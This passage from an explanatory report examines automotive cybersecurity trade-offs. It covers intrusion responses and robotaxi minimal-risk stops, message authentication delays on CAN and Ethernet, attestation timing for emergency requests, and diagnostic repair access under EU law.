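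Hamad and colleagues assumed that the detector was fully reliable, so they did not address false alarms. Because attackers might learn to predict the response, they had the system vary its weights at random by up to 20%. In a simulated attack on a front camera at 70 km/h, two of the three selection methods still chose the safe mode every time, because it scored so far above the alternatives. The slowest method took 30 milliseconds on average to choose a response. A car at 70 km/h travels about 60 centimetres in that time, so the speed of selection is a smaller problem than knowing which response is right.

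Machine learning does not remove that problem if the system learns from too little information. In *Intrusion Response System for In-Vehicle Networks*, presented in 2024, Yoon, Soon and colleagues trained software to choose a defence, which cut the success of simulated attacks by up to 60%. The only information the software receives about the situation is the type of attack, so it cannot take speed or traffic into account. Its options against a flood of random messages include a software update, which counts as a low-cost measure.

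#### Responding in steps

More recent work adjusts the driving itself. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, compute a risk score from three signs of trouble: a gap between the planned and actual curve of the car's path, a short time to collision, and unusual lidar readings. As the score rises, the software blends the planned action *a* with a more cautious one *ã*:

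*u* = (1 − α)*a* + α*ã*

Here *u* is the car's action, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. The cautious action might limit the steering, add some braking or cap the speed. A human operator can override it.

The risk score is 1 − (1 − *w*₁*r*₁)(1 − *w*₂*r*₂)(1 − *w*₃*r*₃), where each *r* measures one sign from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. Wasif and colleagues chose this form so that one strong sign would be enough to raise the alarm. But with equal weights, one sign at its maximum gives a score of 0.33, and all three at their maximum give 0.70. Whether one sign is enough depends on the weights the software learns and the threshold.

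The system was tested in a driving simulator against two attacks, each delivered in five-second bursts every 30 seconds. One altered the steering or acceleration commands by up to half their full range, and the other inserted a phantom obstacle four metres ahead into the lidar data. An attack counted as successful if the car crashed or left the road within three seconds of a burst. By that measure, 34% of the command attacks and 11% of the lidar attacks succeeded. The gentler response is promising, but a third of the command attacks still succeeded, and needless emergency stops that hit nobody were not counted as successes. The altered commands also entered upstream of the safety software, so the test does not show what happens when an attacker reaches the brakes or steering directly.

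A car on a motorway could go through the following steps, moving on only if the evidence gets stronger or control gets worse:

1. Record the evidence and close connections that the car does not need for driving.
2. Slow down, leave a larger gap and compare the suspect unit's data with other sources.
3. Isolate the unit, provided that another one can do its job.
4. Leave at the next exit or pull onto the hard shoulder.
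5. Stop in the lane if the car can no longer steer reliably.

If the car responds in steps, a false alarm usually delays the trip by a few minutes. But each step also gives a real attacker more time, and at 110 km/h the car travels another 300 metres under possible attack for every ten seconds of delay. If the brakes are already responding to forged commands, the car should skip the early steps.

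The later steps work best with an isolated backup channel, a second computer with its own power supply, basic sensors and connection to the brakes and steering. It only needs to be able to stop the car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* cites a design by Ackermann that gives this task to a system separate from the one that normally drives. Isolation protects the backup from an attack on the main network, but not from a flaw that both computers share. Attackers can also target the switch that hands over control. Taylor similarly said in the interview with Fierce Electronics that entering a safe state can open new routes for an attack unless security engineers have considered it.

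### When stopping causes harm

Every sequence of this kind ends with a stationary vehicle. Repeated robotaxi incidents show that this can endanger other people. According to the authorities and news reports that describe them, the cases below were not caused by attacks, but a car that stops because it suspects an attack can obstruct the road in the same way.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

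Waymo's cars could in principle handle a dark traffic light. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the cars treat it as a four-way stop but occasionally ask remote staff for confirmation. The cars passed 7,000 dark signals successfully. At a later hearing, Waymo told the city that a surge of requests had delayed the replies. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had also knocked out mobile phone networks. The confirmation requests, a cautious step for a single car, therefore contributed to a blockage when hundreds of cars made them at once.

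A similar mass stop occurred in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the technology company Baidu, halted in the road. Police attributed this to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the suspected failure had triggered safety stops, which left some passengers on an expressway and led to minor collisions. Police reported no injuries. Some passengers waited for up to two hours (Gioino, *Fortune*, 2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended stopped taxis.

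Over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of battery in the traffic after a fireworks display and blocked roads for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). No safety function had ordered them to stop, but a car that slows down or waits after an alarm could have the same problem, because waiting uses energy that it may need to get out of the way.

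*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, June 2026) collects incidents of this kind. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew. Also in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over in severe weather, as their safety response required, but partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. The paper concludes that a minimal risk condition can reduce the immediate risk of a crash but still leave the road blocked for others. It recommends that vehicles learn to recognise instructions from police and other responders, and that remote staff give them more help.

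The collection does not show how often stopping does harm. Tandon and colleagues describe it as a small sample, and cities and companies report incidents inconsistently. It also does not show that the cars would have done better to keep driving, since nobody knows how many crashes the same rule prevented. The incidents do show that engineers must account for a car's surroundings in the decision to stop, and that the risk grows when many vehicles stop together. Cars in a fleet often run the same software, so one faulty update to an intrusion detector could raise the same false alarm in all of them. Remote staff would then face a queue like the one in San Francisco. Limiting how many cars may stop in one area would help, but some cars would then keep moving during a real attack on the fleet. An attacker might also provoke such stops.

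### Door locks after a crash or loss of power

Once a car has stopped, its occupants may need to get out. Unlocking the doors when the crash sensors trigger is reasonable if the signal is trustworthy. But if the door controller receives a crash message with the wrong authentication code, the safety team wants the doors to unlock. The security team wants them to stay locked, because a thief with access to the network could send the same message to a parked car.

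A crash makes the decision harder because it can damage wiring or restart an ECU, so a genuine crash message may be more likely than most to fail its check. If the controller rejects a genuine message, rescuers have to break in while the occupants wait, whereas accepting a forged one may let a thief empty the car or a robber reach passengers at a traffic light. Wrongly rejecting the message can be fatal, so there is good reason to accept a doubtful one when there is other evidence of a crash. The controller could have its own impact sensor and unlock only if that sensor has registered a blow and the car has come to rest, so that a thief would have to hit the car hard as well as forge the message.

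The choice between the two kinds of building lock also arises when a car loses power. If the doors unlock whenever the power fails, a thief can open a parked car by cutting the battery cable, but if they stay locked, rescuers cannot reach an occupant who is unable to use the inside handle. A small energy reserve in the door can release the lock when the power fails just after an impact, but this does not help an unconscious passenger in a car whose battery catches fire without a collision. Unlocking the doors on power loss whenever a sensor detects someone in the cabin could cover that case, but it would also let a thief open any occupied car by cutting the power.

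The doors must also stay latched while the car is moving, whatever messages the car receives. Once it has stopped, unlocking the doors helps only if passengers can get out safely. In Wuhan, the doors of the stopped robotaxis did open, a traffic police officer said in a video quoted by GDN Online, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic.

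## How much delay does authenticating sensor data add, and when does it matter?

Authentication adds delay even when every code is correct, because the sender has to compute the code, the network has to carry it, and the receiver has to verify it before acting on the message.

In tests on self-driving prototypes, authentication added about 0.03 milliseconds of delay. A car at 110 km/h travels about 3 centimetres per millisecond, so that delay before braking adds about one millimetre to the stopping distance, which is harmless. Authentication becomes a safety problem when it makes messages miss their deadlines. This happens if the network has no room for the extra data, or if a processor cannot check messages as fast as they arrive.

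### How the tag and the counter work

AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) describes a common method, known as SecOC. AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes shared software specifications. In the usual form of SecOC, the sender and all receivers of a message hold the same secret key, and a message goes through four steps:

1. The sender joins together a 16-bit number that identifies the kind of message, the data itself and the full freshness value, here a counter.
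2. From these and the key it computes the message authentication code, or tag.
3. It sends the data with a shortened freshness value and a shortened tag, and then increases the counter.
4. The receiver works out the full freshness value, computes its own tag from the data that arrived, and compares the two tags.

The sender transmits only the last bits of the counter, because the receiver keeps its own count and can fill in the rest. Suppose the sender transmits 8 bits, which count from 0 to 255 and then restart, and the last valid message was number 1,000, which carried the value 232. If the next message carries 233, its number is 1,001, but if it carries 5, the counter must have passed 1,024 and the number is 1,029. An attacker who replays message 990 sends the value 222, which the receiver interprets as 1,246. The comparison fails because the old tag was computed for 990.

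If each message carries 8 bits of the counter, a receiver can miss 255 messages in a row and still work out the full counter value. With 4 bits it can miss only 15, or 0.15 seconds of a message sent every 10 milliseconds. If a tag does not match, SecOC lets the receiver try the next possible counter value, up to a limit that the designers set, before it discards the message. A higher limit helps the receiver recover from lost messages, but it also takes more time and gives a forged tag more chances to match.

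### Fitting a tag into a CAN message

A classic CAN message holds 64 bits of data. SecOC has three standard profiles. One combines a 24-bit tag with 8 bits of the counter, and another, meant for CAN, a 28-bit tag with 4 bits of the counter. Each fills half the data space. The third has a 24-bit tag and no freshness value, so it takes less space but doesn't protect against replay.

These tags are short. AUTOSAR cites guidance from the US standards institute NIST that tags of 64 bits or more give sufficient protection against guessing, and leaves shorter ones to the judgement of a security expert. A 64-bit tag would fill the whole message. The chance of guessing an *n*-bit tag is 2⁻ⁿ per try, so an attacker who sends 100 forged messages a second would need the following times:

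| Tag length | Chance per try | Average time to the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 1 in 16.8 million | 47 hours |
| 28 bits | 1 in 268 million | 31 days |
| 64 bits | 1 in 18 billion billion | 5.8 billion years |

With a 24-bit tag, an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding within the first 28 minutes, and one with access to 1,000 cars would succeed in one of them about every three minutes. The effect of a single success depends on the message. The next genuine reading replaces a forged wheel speed within 10 milliseconds, but one forged command can unlock the doors. A hundred failed checks a second would also be a strong sign of an attack, so a vehicle that monitors failures could react long before the 47 hours have passed.

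#### Longer messages and longer queues

If the data already fills all 8 bytes, the tag and counter need a second message. Ikumapayi, Olufowobi and colleagues give a formula in *CANASTA* for the longest time a message can occupy the bus. In the standard format, a message with *D* bytes of data takes up to 55 + 10*D* bits. A full message takes up to 135 bits, and adding a second message with 4 bytes brings the maximum to 230. On a bus that carries 500,000 bits a second, this raises the maximum time from 0.27 to 0.46 milliseconds. A vehicle moving at 110 km/h travels about 6 millimetres in the added time.

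The queue matters more. Only one message can use a CAN bus at a time, and the most urgent goes first. A less urgent message has to wait for all the others, and authentication has made those longer too. Ikumapayi and colleagues calculated the worst case for 18 messages on the instrument-cluster bus of a BMW E90, which runs at 100,000 bits a second. Four of them show the range:

| Message | Sent every | Worst-case delay without tags | With 24-bit tags and 8-bit counters |
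|---|---|---|---|
| Torque, clutch and brake status | 10 ms | 2.7 ms | 3.65 ms |
| Wheel speeds | 10 ms | 6.15 ms | 9.4 ms |
| Vehicle speed | 100 ms | 10.65 ms | 37.85 ms |
| Seat belt status | 5,000 ms | 29.4 ms | 98.3 ms |

Authentication more than triples the delay of the seat belt message, but this message has five seconds to arrive. It adds only 3.25 milliseconds to the delay of the wheel speeds, but that leaves just 0.6 milliseconds before the next reading is due. If each tag is sent in its own message, the worst-case delay for the wheel speeds becomes 10.35 milliseconds and they miss their deadline. Ikumapayi and colleagues calculated the same worst-case delay when only every tenth message had a tag. Sending fewer tags reduces the average load, but the worst case still has to include several tags being due at once.

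Tags can overload a busier network. Ikumapayi and colleagues also examined an older SAE benchmark with 15 messages on a bus that carries 125,000 bits a second. By their formula, the messages need up to 84% of the bus's time without tags and 134% with them. Above 100%, the backlog grows until some of the less urgent messages never get through.

Another option is to send one tag for each batch of messages. Earlier researchers proposed this for trucks, with one-second batches. The receiver must then either act on unverified messages or wait for up to a second, in which time a vehicle at 110 km/h travels up to 31 metres. A brake command cannot be delayed that long, so batching can reveal a forged one only after it has taken effect.

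Newer versions of CAN largely remove the problem. CAN FD messages hold up to 64 bytes and CAN XL messages up to 2,048, so a tag usually fits beside the data. In calculations on thousands of randomly generated sets of messages, tags on classic CAN sharply increased missed deadlines once the original messages filled 30 to 40% of the bus. On CAN XL, tags made little difference until the load reached about 90%. These theoretical results leave out the time an ECU needs to compute and check each tag, and the CAN XL figures are based on a 2022 draft of its specification.

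### Deadlines and throughput on Ethernet

Lidars and cameras produce far too much data for classic CAN, so newer vehicles connect them by Ethernet. Allen, Bowden and colleagues, in *WIP*, a 2023 paper on authentication in these networks, collected typical requirements from earlier research:

| Data | Megabits per second | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|---|
| Critical control | 0.5–1 | 0.1 ms |
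| Normal control | 0.5–1 | 5–50 ms |
| Radar | 0.1–15 | 10 ms |
| Lidar | 20–100 | 10 ms |
| Ultrasonic sensors | 0.01–0.23 | 20 ms |
| Compressed camera video | about 52 | 33 ms |

The strictest deadline exists because control software corrects the motors and brakes many times a second and relies on regular inputs. A value that arrives too late for one round of corrections may be no more useful than a lost one. The deadline has little to do with stopping distance, since a car at 110 km/h moves only 3 millimetres in 0.1 milliseconds.

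The standard way to authenticate Ethernet traffic is MACsec, which adds a tag to every frame (Ethernet's unit of data) and checks it at the other end of the cable. Allen and colleagues report measurements by Pena and colleagues, who sent frames of various sizes through a set of switches. The delay was between 0.009 and 0.055 milliseconds without MACsec, and MACsec in hardware changed it by less than 0.001 milliseconds. That change is small enough for even the strictest deadline in the table.

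Authentication in software was too slow for the volume of data. Throughput fell by 44% when Pena and colleagues used Linux's MACsec software instead of hardware. Another group that Allen and colleagues cite reached only 2.87 megabits per second with MACsec software. On a development board for cars, the same group reached about 14 megabits per second with the fastest of six software methods. A dedicated security module raised the speed of one of the slower methods from 3 to 81 megabits per second, which is enough for most sensors but not for the most demanding lidar.

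Insufficient throughput is much worse than a fixed delay because the backlog keeps growing. Suppose a lidar sends 100 megabits per second to an ECU that can check only 14. After one second, 86 megabits are waiting, and the newest measurement will not be checked for another six seconds. By then, a car at 110 km/h has travelled almost 190 metres. In practice, the memory would fill up and the ECU would discard measurements, so the car would brake on incomplete data.

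Allen and colleagues also timed Gatekeeper, a design in which every message passes through a central computer that checks it and authenticates it to the receivers. Computing or checking one authentication tag mostly took 0.01 to 0.02 milliseconds, but the whole process took more than 0.1 milliseconds, even with one receiver and excluding transit time. The test was a simulation on ordinary computers, which slowed transit, so the results reflect the number of steps in the design more than the delay in a real car.

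#### The slowest message in a thousand

Blåberg Kristoffersson (2022) tested software authentication for Einride, a Swedish maker of driverless trucks, in the Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis *Zero Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Networks Utilizing Automotive Ethernet*. Small Intel computers stood in for the sensors and sent data to a computer similar to the one that drives Einride's truck. The thesis compared MACsec with IPsec, which adds one tag to a whole internet packet instead of one to each frame. To pass, a protocol had to deliver 99.9% of messages within 2 milliseconds, reduce throughput by at most 5% and use at most 5% of the main computer's processing power.

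| Protection | 99.9% of messages arrived within | Megabits per second | Processor load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 ms | 956 | 2.3% |
| MACsec | 1.20 ms | 935 | 8.0% |
| IPsec | 1.62 ms | 939 | 7.3% |

The delays come from a test with 950 lidar-sized packets a second, and the other two columns come from separate tests at full speed. MACsec was faster partly because the receiver could check each frame as it arrived, whereas with IPsec it first had to reassemble a packet from many frames. In these tests, both protocols met the limits for delay and throughput but slightly exceeded the limit for processor load. The load seemed to grow with the amount of sensor data, so a vehicle with more sensors would exceed the limit by more. Blåberg Kristoffersson concluded that the truck might need hardware support.

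In a second test, which replayed recorded sensor data, the median IPsec message took less than 1 millisecond, but the slowest 0.1% took more than 3.5. The thesis attributes this to a smaller sample and still considers IPsec fast enough. At 950 messages a second, however, nearly one message every second would be this slow, on average. A safety team would have to find the cause of these delays or show that the vehicle can cope with them.

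In a 2018 experiment, Silva Junior, Freitas de Araujo-Filho and Campelo traced such outliers to the way the operating system managed memory when it sent a frame (*Experimental Evaluation of Cryptography Overhead in Automotive Safety-Critical Communication*). They connected two cheap boards with built-in encryption hardware and tried 48 combinations of message size and cryptographic method, running each 3,600 times. Every message arrived within their limit of 2.5 milliseconds, but the slowest took far longer than the average. Testing only the cryptography would miss this kind of delay.

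#### Measurements in self-driving prototypes

The most realistic test took place in four self-driving prototypes from a German research project. For *Holistic Security Engineering for Software-Defined Road Vehicles*, a dissertation at the University of Passau, Püllen (2024) sent test messages back and forth between pairs of the vehicles' computers, with and without authentication. Authentication lengthened the average round trip by 0.033 milliseconds, or 5.7%. The largest increase for any pair was 0.074 milliseconds. The fastest functions in the vehicles expect new data every 10 milliseconds, so the average added delay took up about 0.33% of that interval.

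The delay depended heavily on the authentication method. On the vehicle's central computer, SipHash took about 1.2 microseconds (millionths of a second) to compute the tag for a 1,440-byte message, while the widely used HMAC-SHA256 took 38 microseconds. Püllen chose SipHash for the vehicles.

The driving software belonged to other project partners, so Püllen replaced it with placeholders that passed messages on without processing them. The percentage would probably be lower with real software, because driving functions take much longer than passing on a message. However, the processors in the test had little else to do, so the experiment does not show how long a tag waits when a computer is also busy recognising pedestrians.

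These Ethernet figures date from 2024 or earlier. Newer chips check tags faster, but newer sensors produce more data, so a manufacturer has to repeat the tests with its own hardware at full load.

### Camera links

The camera figure in the table of requirements is for compressed video, but manufacturers increasingly want raw images for their central computers. A camera with 8 million pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 images a second produces 2.9 gigabits per second, about 35 times what the security module on the development board could handle. Such a camera usually has no general-purpose processor, so authentication has to run in fixed hardware.

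Designers then have to decide which chips create and check the tags. They can protect each cable separately, from one communication chip to the next, as MACsec and ASA Motion Link (a connection standard for cameras and displays) do. Or they can protect the images all the way from the chip that produces them to the chip that processes them, as the security extensions of the industry body MIPI do.

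Matheus and Zerna (2023), in *Securing Future High-Speed Video and Sensor Data Architectures*, argue for protecting data on each cable rather than end to end. In their example, a car has four cameras that send images to two processors, one for automated driving and one for parking. Protecting each cable requires four pairs of chips that trust each other, while end-to-end protection requires eight. End-to-end protection also ties the camera to the processor, which makes it harder to combine parts from different suppliers. Matheus and Zerna worked for BMW and the chip company Aviva Links, and their article promotes ASA Motion Link.

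Protecting each cable separately leaves a gap at every chip that joins or forwards the video streams. Such a chip checks the incoming tag and creates a new one for the next cable, so an attacker who controls the chip can change the image in between. End-to-end protection would reveal the change. The gap hardly matters for a camera connected directly to its processor, but it matters more when several cameras share a forwarding chip. Designers can add end-to-end protection for the most important data, but the system must then compute and check a second set of tags.

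### Messages from outside the vehicle

A manufacturer can install shared secret keys in all the ECUs of one car, but it cannot share a key with every other car and traffic light because too many people would have access to it. Messages between vehicles and roadside equipment therefore usually carry digital signatures, which the sender creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key.

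SecOC also allows signatures, but AUTOSAR notes that the receiver needs the complete signature to check it, so designers cannot shorten it as they can a tag. Common signatures today are 64 bytes long. Signatures made with ML-DSA, a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, are at least 2,420 bytes long. Sending one over classic CAN would take 303 messages and about 82 milliseconds on an otherwise empty bus at 500,000 bits a second, and it would not even fit into a single CAN XL message. Quantum computers are a much smaller threat to tags made with a shared secret key, so traffic inside the vehicle can keep using these tags.

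#### How old may the evidence be?

A valid signature shows who sent a message, but the sender's software may have been under an attacker's control when it signed. Attestation addresses this by having a computer produce evidence of which software it is running, which a verifier compares with a list of approved software. Producing the evidence takes time, so systems often renew it at intervals and rely on the latest result.

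*Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) studies how the delay from security checks affects an urgent request. An emergency vehicle approaching a junction asks a roadside computer for a green light. Before the vehicle arrives, the computer has to check the vehicle's identity, check the latest evidence about the computer's own software, and decide. The software check is needed because an attacker who had altered the software could grant or refuse any request.

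Their rule has two margins, and the vehicle gets its green light only if neither is negative:

- The response margin is *D* − (*t*_d − *t*_r), where *D* is the time the vehicle needs to reach the junction, *t*_r is the time of the request and *t*_d is the time of the decision. It is negative if the decision comes too late.
- The freshness margin is *F* − (*t*_d − *t*_a), where *t*_a is the time at which the roadside computer's evidence was produced and *F* is the greatest age the operator accepts. It is negative if the evidence is too old.

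Nikou and colleagues set *F* equal to *D*, so the evidence may be no older than the time the vehicle has left. Suppose a vehicle travelling at 110 km/h makes its request 50 metres from the junction, which it will reach in 1.64 seconds. If the decision takes 0.56 seconds, the response margin is 1.08 seconds. But if the evidence was already 1.5 seconds old when the vehicle made the request, it is 2.06 seconds old at the decision, and the computer refuses the request because the evidence is over the 1.64-second limit.

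In their experiment a driving simulator supplied the vehicle's speed and position, and real hardware handled the request. In 95% of 50 trials the decision took no more than 0.56 seconds. From this Nikou and colleagues calculated how far from the junction the vehicle has to make its request:

| Age of the evidence at the request | At 50 km/h | At 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| New | 8 m | 17 m |
| 2 seconds | 36 m | 78 m |
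| 10 seconds | 147 m | 323 m |

The system renewed its evidence every 2 seconds and tolerated gaps of up to 10 seconds. Of 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of evidence, 46 met the rule with renewal every 2 seconds, but only 24 did with renewal every 10 seconds. When the decision was five times slower, 27 met the rule. An operator can change the renewal interval in the settings, but speeding up the decision may require new equipment.

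The longer distances result from the choice of *F*. If the operator accepted evidence up to 11 seconds old at any speed, 17 metres would be enough in every row at 110 km/h, but an attacker's altered software could go unnoticed for up to 11 seconds. A strict limit can also lead to deaths, because a refusal may delay an ambulance, so the choice of *F* has to account for both security and safety.

The experiment was a pilot, and its exact figures are specific to the equipment used. The messages travelled over an ordinary computer network instead of vehicle radio, and the 50 trials ran without other traffic. When Nikou and colleagues flooded the network, the average decision time rose from 0.42 to 0.54 seconds, but they ran only seven such trials. The calculation also leaves out the time a traffic light needs to stop cross traffic safely, so a real vehicle would have to send its request from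 further away.

### The cost of speed, and deceived sensors

With the right hardware, authentication inside the vehicle can meet even the strictest deadlines, but that hardware adds cost. One extra euro per ECU adds up to 50 million euros for a model with 50 ECUs per car and a million sales. Allen and colleagues judged in 2023 that fast security hardware in every ECU would be prohibitively expensive. They proposed putting it only in the few powerful controllers that each manage one area of the car. Each controller would recognise the ECUs in its area by the socket they are plugged into, and would block any message that an ECU should not be sending. This saves most of the cost but gives no protection against somebody who can reach the cables. Other manufacturers seem to have found the price acceptable, since Matheus and Zerna wrote in the same year that many had already selected MACsec for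 their Ethernet networks.

For sensors that cannot compute tags, Blåberg Kristoffersson tested a small computer on the cable that adds MACsec for them. Under load, 99.9% of messages arrived within 1.34 milliseconds. But the extra computer could fail and cut off the sensor, and an attacker could unplug the sensor and connect a false one.

More hardware also does not help when a sensor measures the wrong thing. An attacker by the roadside can fire laser pulses at a lidar so that it registers an obstacle on an empty road. The lidar adds the false obstacle to its object list and sends the list with a correct tag and a fresh counter value. The braking ECU accepts the message because it did come from the lidar. With shared keys, every ECU that can check a tag can also create one, so an attacker who takes over any receiver of the lidar's list can forge the list.

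A second sensor of a different type can expose the phantom, but comparing the two takes time. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can take up to 33 milliseconds to provide a new one, and a car at 110 km/h travels about a metre in that time. The longest wait is about a thousand times the average authentication delay Püllen measured.

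## Can a vehicle be open to repair and updates but closed to attackers?

A sensor can also measure the wrong thing without an attack if a repair has left it pointing slightly to one side. To correct this, a workshop has to change values stored in the vehicle, and an attacker with the same access could misalign the sensor on purpose. Diagnostic access means the interfaces through which workshops, inspectors and manufacturers read faults, run tests and load software. The best known is the on-board diagnostics (OBD) port, a standard socket usually found below the dashboard.

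Safety depends on access to a vehicle's electronics throughout its life. A mechanic reads fault codes to find out why the automatic brakes have switched off, and operates the brake valves one at a time to test a repair. Cameras, radars and lidars need calibration after they are moved or replaced. Inspectors check for electronic faults they cannot see, and crash investigators read out the recorded speed and braking. This access matters more in a driverless vehicle, because nobody is at the wheel to notice that the brakes feel soft.

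### What the diagnostic services can do

ISO 14229 defines a widely used set of commands called Unified Diagnostic Services. A tool sends a request to an ECU, which carries it out or refuses.

| Service | Use in a workshop | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Read faults and data | Find a failed sensor | Learn which units and software the vehicle has |
| Clear fault codes | Check that a fault does not return | Remove traces |
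| Run a routine | Test a brake valve, calibrate a camera | Operate a part at the wrong moment |
| Silence an ECU's normal messages | Free the network for a software installation | Hide a sensor's data from other units |
| Reset an ECU | Restart it after a repair | Interrupt its work |
| Load software | Install a patch | Install altered software |

A request to silence an ECU looks the same whoever sends it, so the ECU needs other evidence before accepting it. The attacker may also be far away. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep through its cellular connection and used diagnostic commands to disable the brakes, though only at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States and later fitted new models with a gateway that filters diagnostic requests.

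### What the controls cost

The oldest common protection is challenge and response. The ECU sends a random number, the tool uses a secret to compute an answer, and the ECU unlocks if the answer is correct. This works without an internet connection, which helps in a remote workshop or at the scene of a crash. But if many tools contain the same secret, a leak from one tool exposes every vehicle that relies on that secret. ECUs often block further attempts for some minutes after a few wrong answers, which slows guessing but also locks out a workshop with a faulty tool.

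ISO 14229 has also included certificate-based authentication since 2020. A certificate is a file, signed by an authority the vehicle trusts, that links a key to its holder. The tool presents the certificate and proves that it has the key. A certificate can limit its holder to certain tasks. It can also expire after a day, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. However, repairs then depend on somebody issuing certificates and on a working server. If a manufacturer goes bankrupt and its server shuts down, its vehicles may stay on the road for years with no way to calibrate a new sensor.

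A gateway checks requests from the diagnostic port before they reach the vehicle's networks. It can let anyone read fault codes but require authentication for commands that change something. It also protects older ECUs whose own defences are weak. If a crash destroys the gateway, though, investigators lose their usual route to the intact ECUs behind it and may have to remove each unit and read it separately.

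Many ECUs also reject commands to reset, stop transmitting or load software unless the vehicle is stationary. Safety and security engineers both want this rule, but it hinders some repairs. Certain faults appear only on the road, and many front cameras calibrate themselves during a drive while a diagnostic tool runs a routine. A roller brake tester turns the wheels while the car stands still, so an ECU that relies on wheel speed would reject the test. The ECU could treat movement on only one axle as a sign of a test bench, but an attacker who can forge wheel speeds could imitate that.

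### A new windscreen and a missing certificate

Suppose a stone cracks the windscreen of a car that uses a camera behind the glass for steering and braking. An independent workshop fits new glass, which leaves the camera pointing one degree to the right. Belron, the parent company of the windscreen repairer Carglass, notes that recalibration after such a job requires access to the car's data stream. The car's gateway requires a certificate for that access. The workshop has applied for one but not received it, and the customer needs the car that evening.

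A one-degree error shifts the apparent position of an object 50 metres ahead by 87 centimetres, and of one 100 metres ahead by 1.75 metres, about half the width of a lane. The car may calculate that a pedestrian standing in its lane is outside it, and brake too late. It may also mistake a car parked beside its path for one in its path, and brake unnecessarily.

If the camera's ECU detects that the camera needs calibration, it can switch off the functions that depend on it, leaving the car without automatic braking until a dealer calibrates the camera. But if the workshop never unplugged the camera, the ECU may keep using the old calibration values and report no fault. If the car then steers oddly, an attentive driver might notice, but nobody would in an empty robotaxi.

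Security requires that only authenticated tools can change calibration values, while safety requires that a camera be calibrated before the car relies on it again. A design can meet both requirements if every competent workshop can get a certificate in time, so the conflict comes from how the manufacturer organises access. The camera can reduce the danger by estimating its own alignment from lane markings and switching itself off if the error is too large. This requires no certificate, but the car still needs repair.

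Lack of access is common in the United States, according to *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026). In its survey of independent mechanics, 88% had turned away a repair in the past year because they lacked the software tools. Most of the shops also lacked the brand-specific equipment to calibrate driver-assistance sensors. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly all work for organisations that campaign for easier repair, and the survey did not measure how many cars left with an uncalibrated sensor. A shop that turns a customer away may send the car to a dealer, but this is harder where dealers are far apart. More than a million Americans live over 100 miles from the nearest Nissan dealer.

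### Repair access in European law

Carglass and the German repair chain ATU sued FCA Italy, a carmaker in the Stellantis group, over its gateway. To clear fault codes, calibrate sensors or activate parts, a workshop had to register with FCA, pay for a subscription and connect its tool to FCA's server. The same conditions applied to FCA's authorised repairers. FCA argued that it needed these conditions to meet the UN cybersecurity regulation.

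The European Court of Justice ruled against these conditions in October 2023 in case C-296/22 (*Sentenza della Corte (Ottava Sezione)*, 2023, in Italian). It held that manufacturers may not impose conditions on access that the EU's vehicle approval law does not contain. The UN regulation did not help FCA, because it expressly leaves laws on access untouched. The court feared that manufacturers who could set their own conditions might make access impossible in practice. It also held that manufacturers must ensure safety when they design and build a vehicle, and not at the expense of independent businesses.

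The concern about competition is reasonable, since manufacturers and their dealers profit when a rival cannot complete a repair. The argument about design is weaker, because a gateway is part of a vehicle's design, and no design can distinguish a mechanic from an attacker without some evidence of who is requesting access. The court accepted that the law allowed conditions for security functions and for reprogramming. But Morgan Lewis' *European Court of Justice Facilitates Access to Vehicle Data for Independent* (2023) pointed out that the court did not explain which other protections were permissible. According to the law firm Noerr's *Delegated Regulation sets out new guidelines for secure gateways, OBD access*, in practice people took the judgment to forbid any measure that made independent access even slightly harder.

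The European Commission had planned a separate law on vehicle data. After the judgment it dropped the plan and chose to amend the existing rules, a change that Brunamonti, in *Access to OBD, turnaround from the Commission*, called surprising and somewhat worrying. The amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026), took effect on 23 June 2026. It acknowledges that the earlier law prevented manufacturers from protecting diagnostic access effectively, and it sets limits on what they may now demand:

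| Task | Who may have to prove their identity | Connection to the manufacturer's server |
|---|---|---|
| Reading fault codes | Nobody | None |
| Reading standard values for a periodic inspection | The tool and its maker | Once, for credentials that last at least 30 days |
| Testing parts, most calibration | Also the workshop | Once, for credentials that may expire after 24 hours |
| Setting up a replacement ECU, some calibration | Also the workshop | Throughout the work |
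| Reprogramming an ECU | Usually also the employee | Throughout the work |

The maker of the diagnostic tool vouches for the workshop, so the workshop does not have to register with each carmaker. The carmaker normally sees only a pseudonym, which makes it harder to use the records to win over a competitor's customers. It can learn the real identity when it investigates a security incident or a liability claim. The carmaker may not charge for ordinary access, and it may reject a workshop only for lacking liability insurance or a legitimate business in the car trade.

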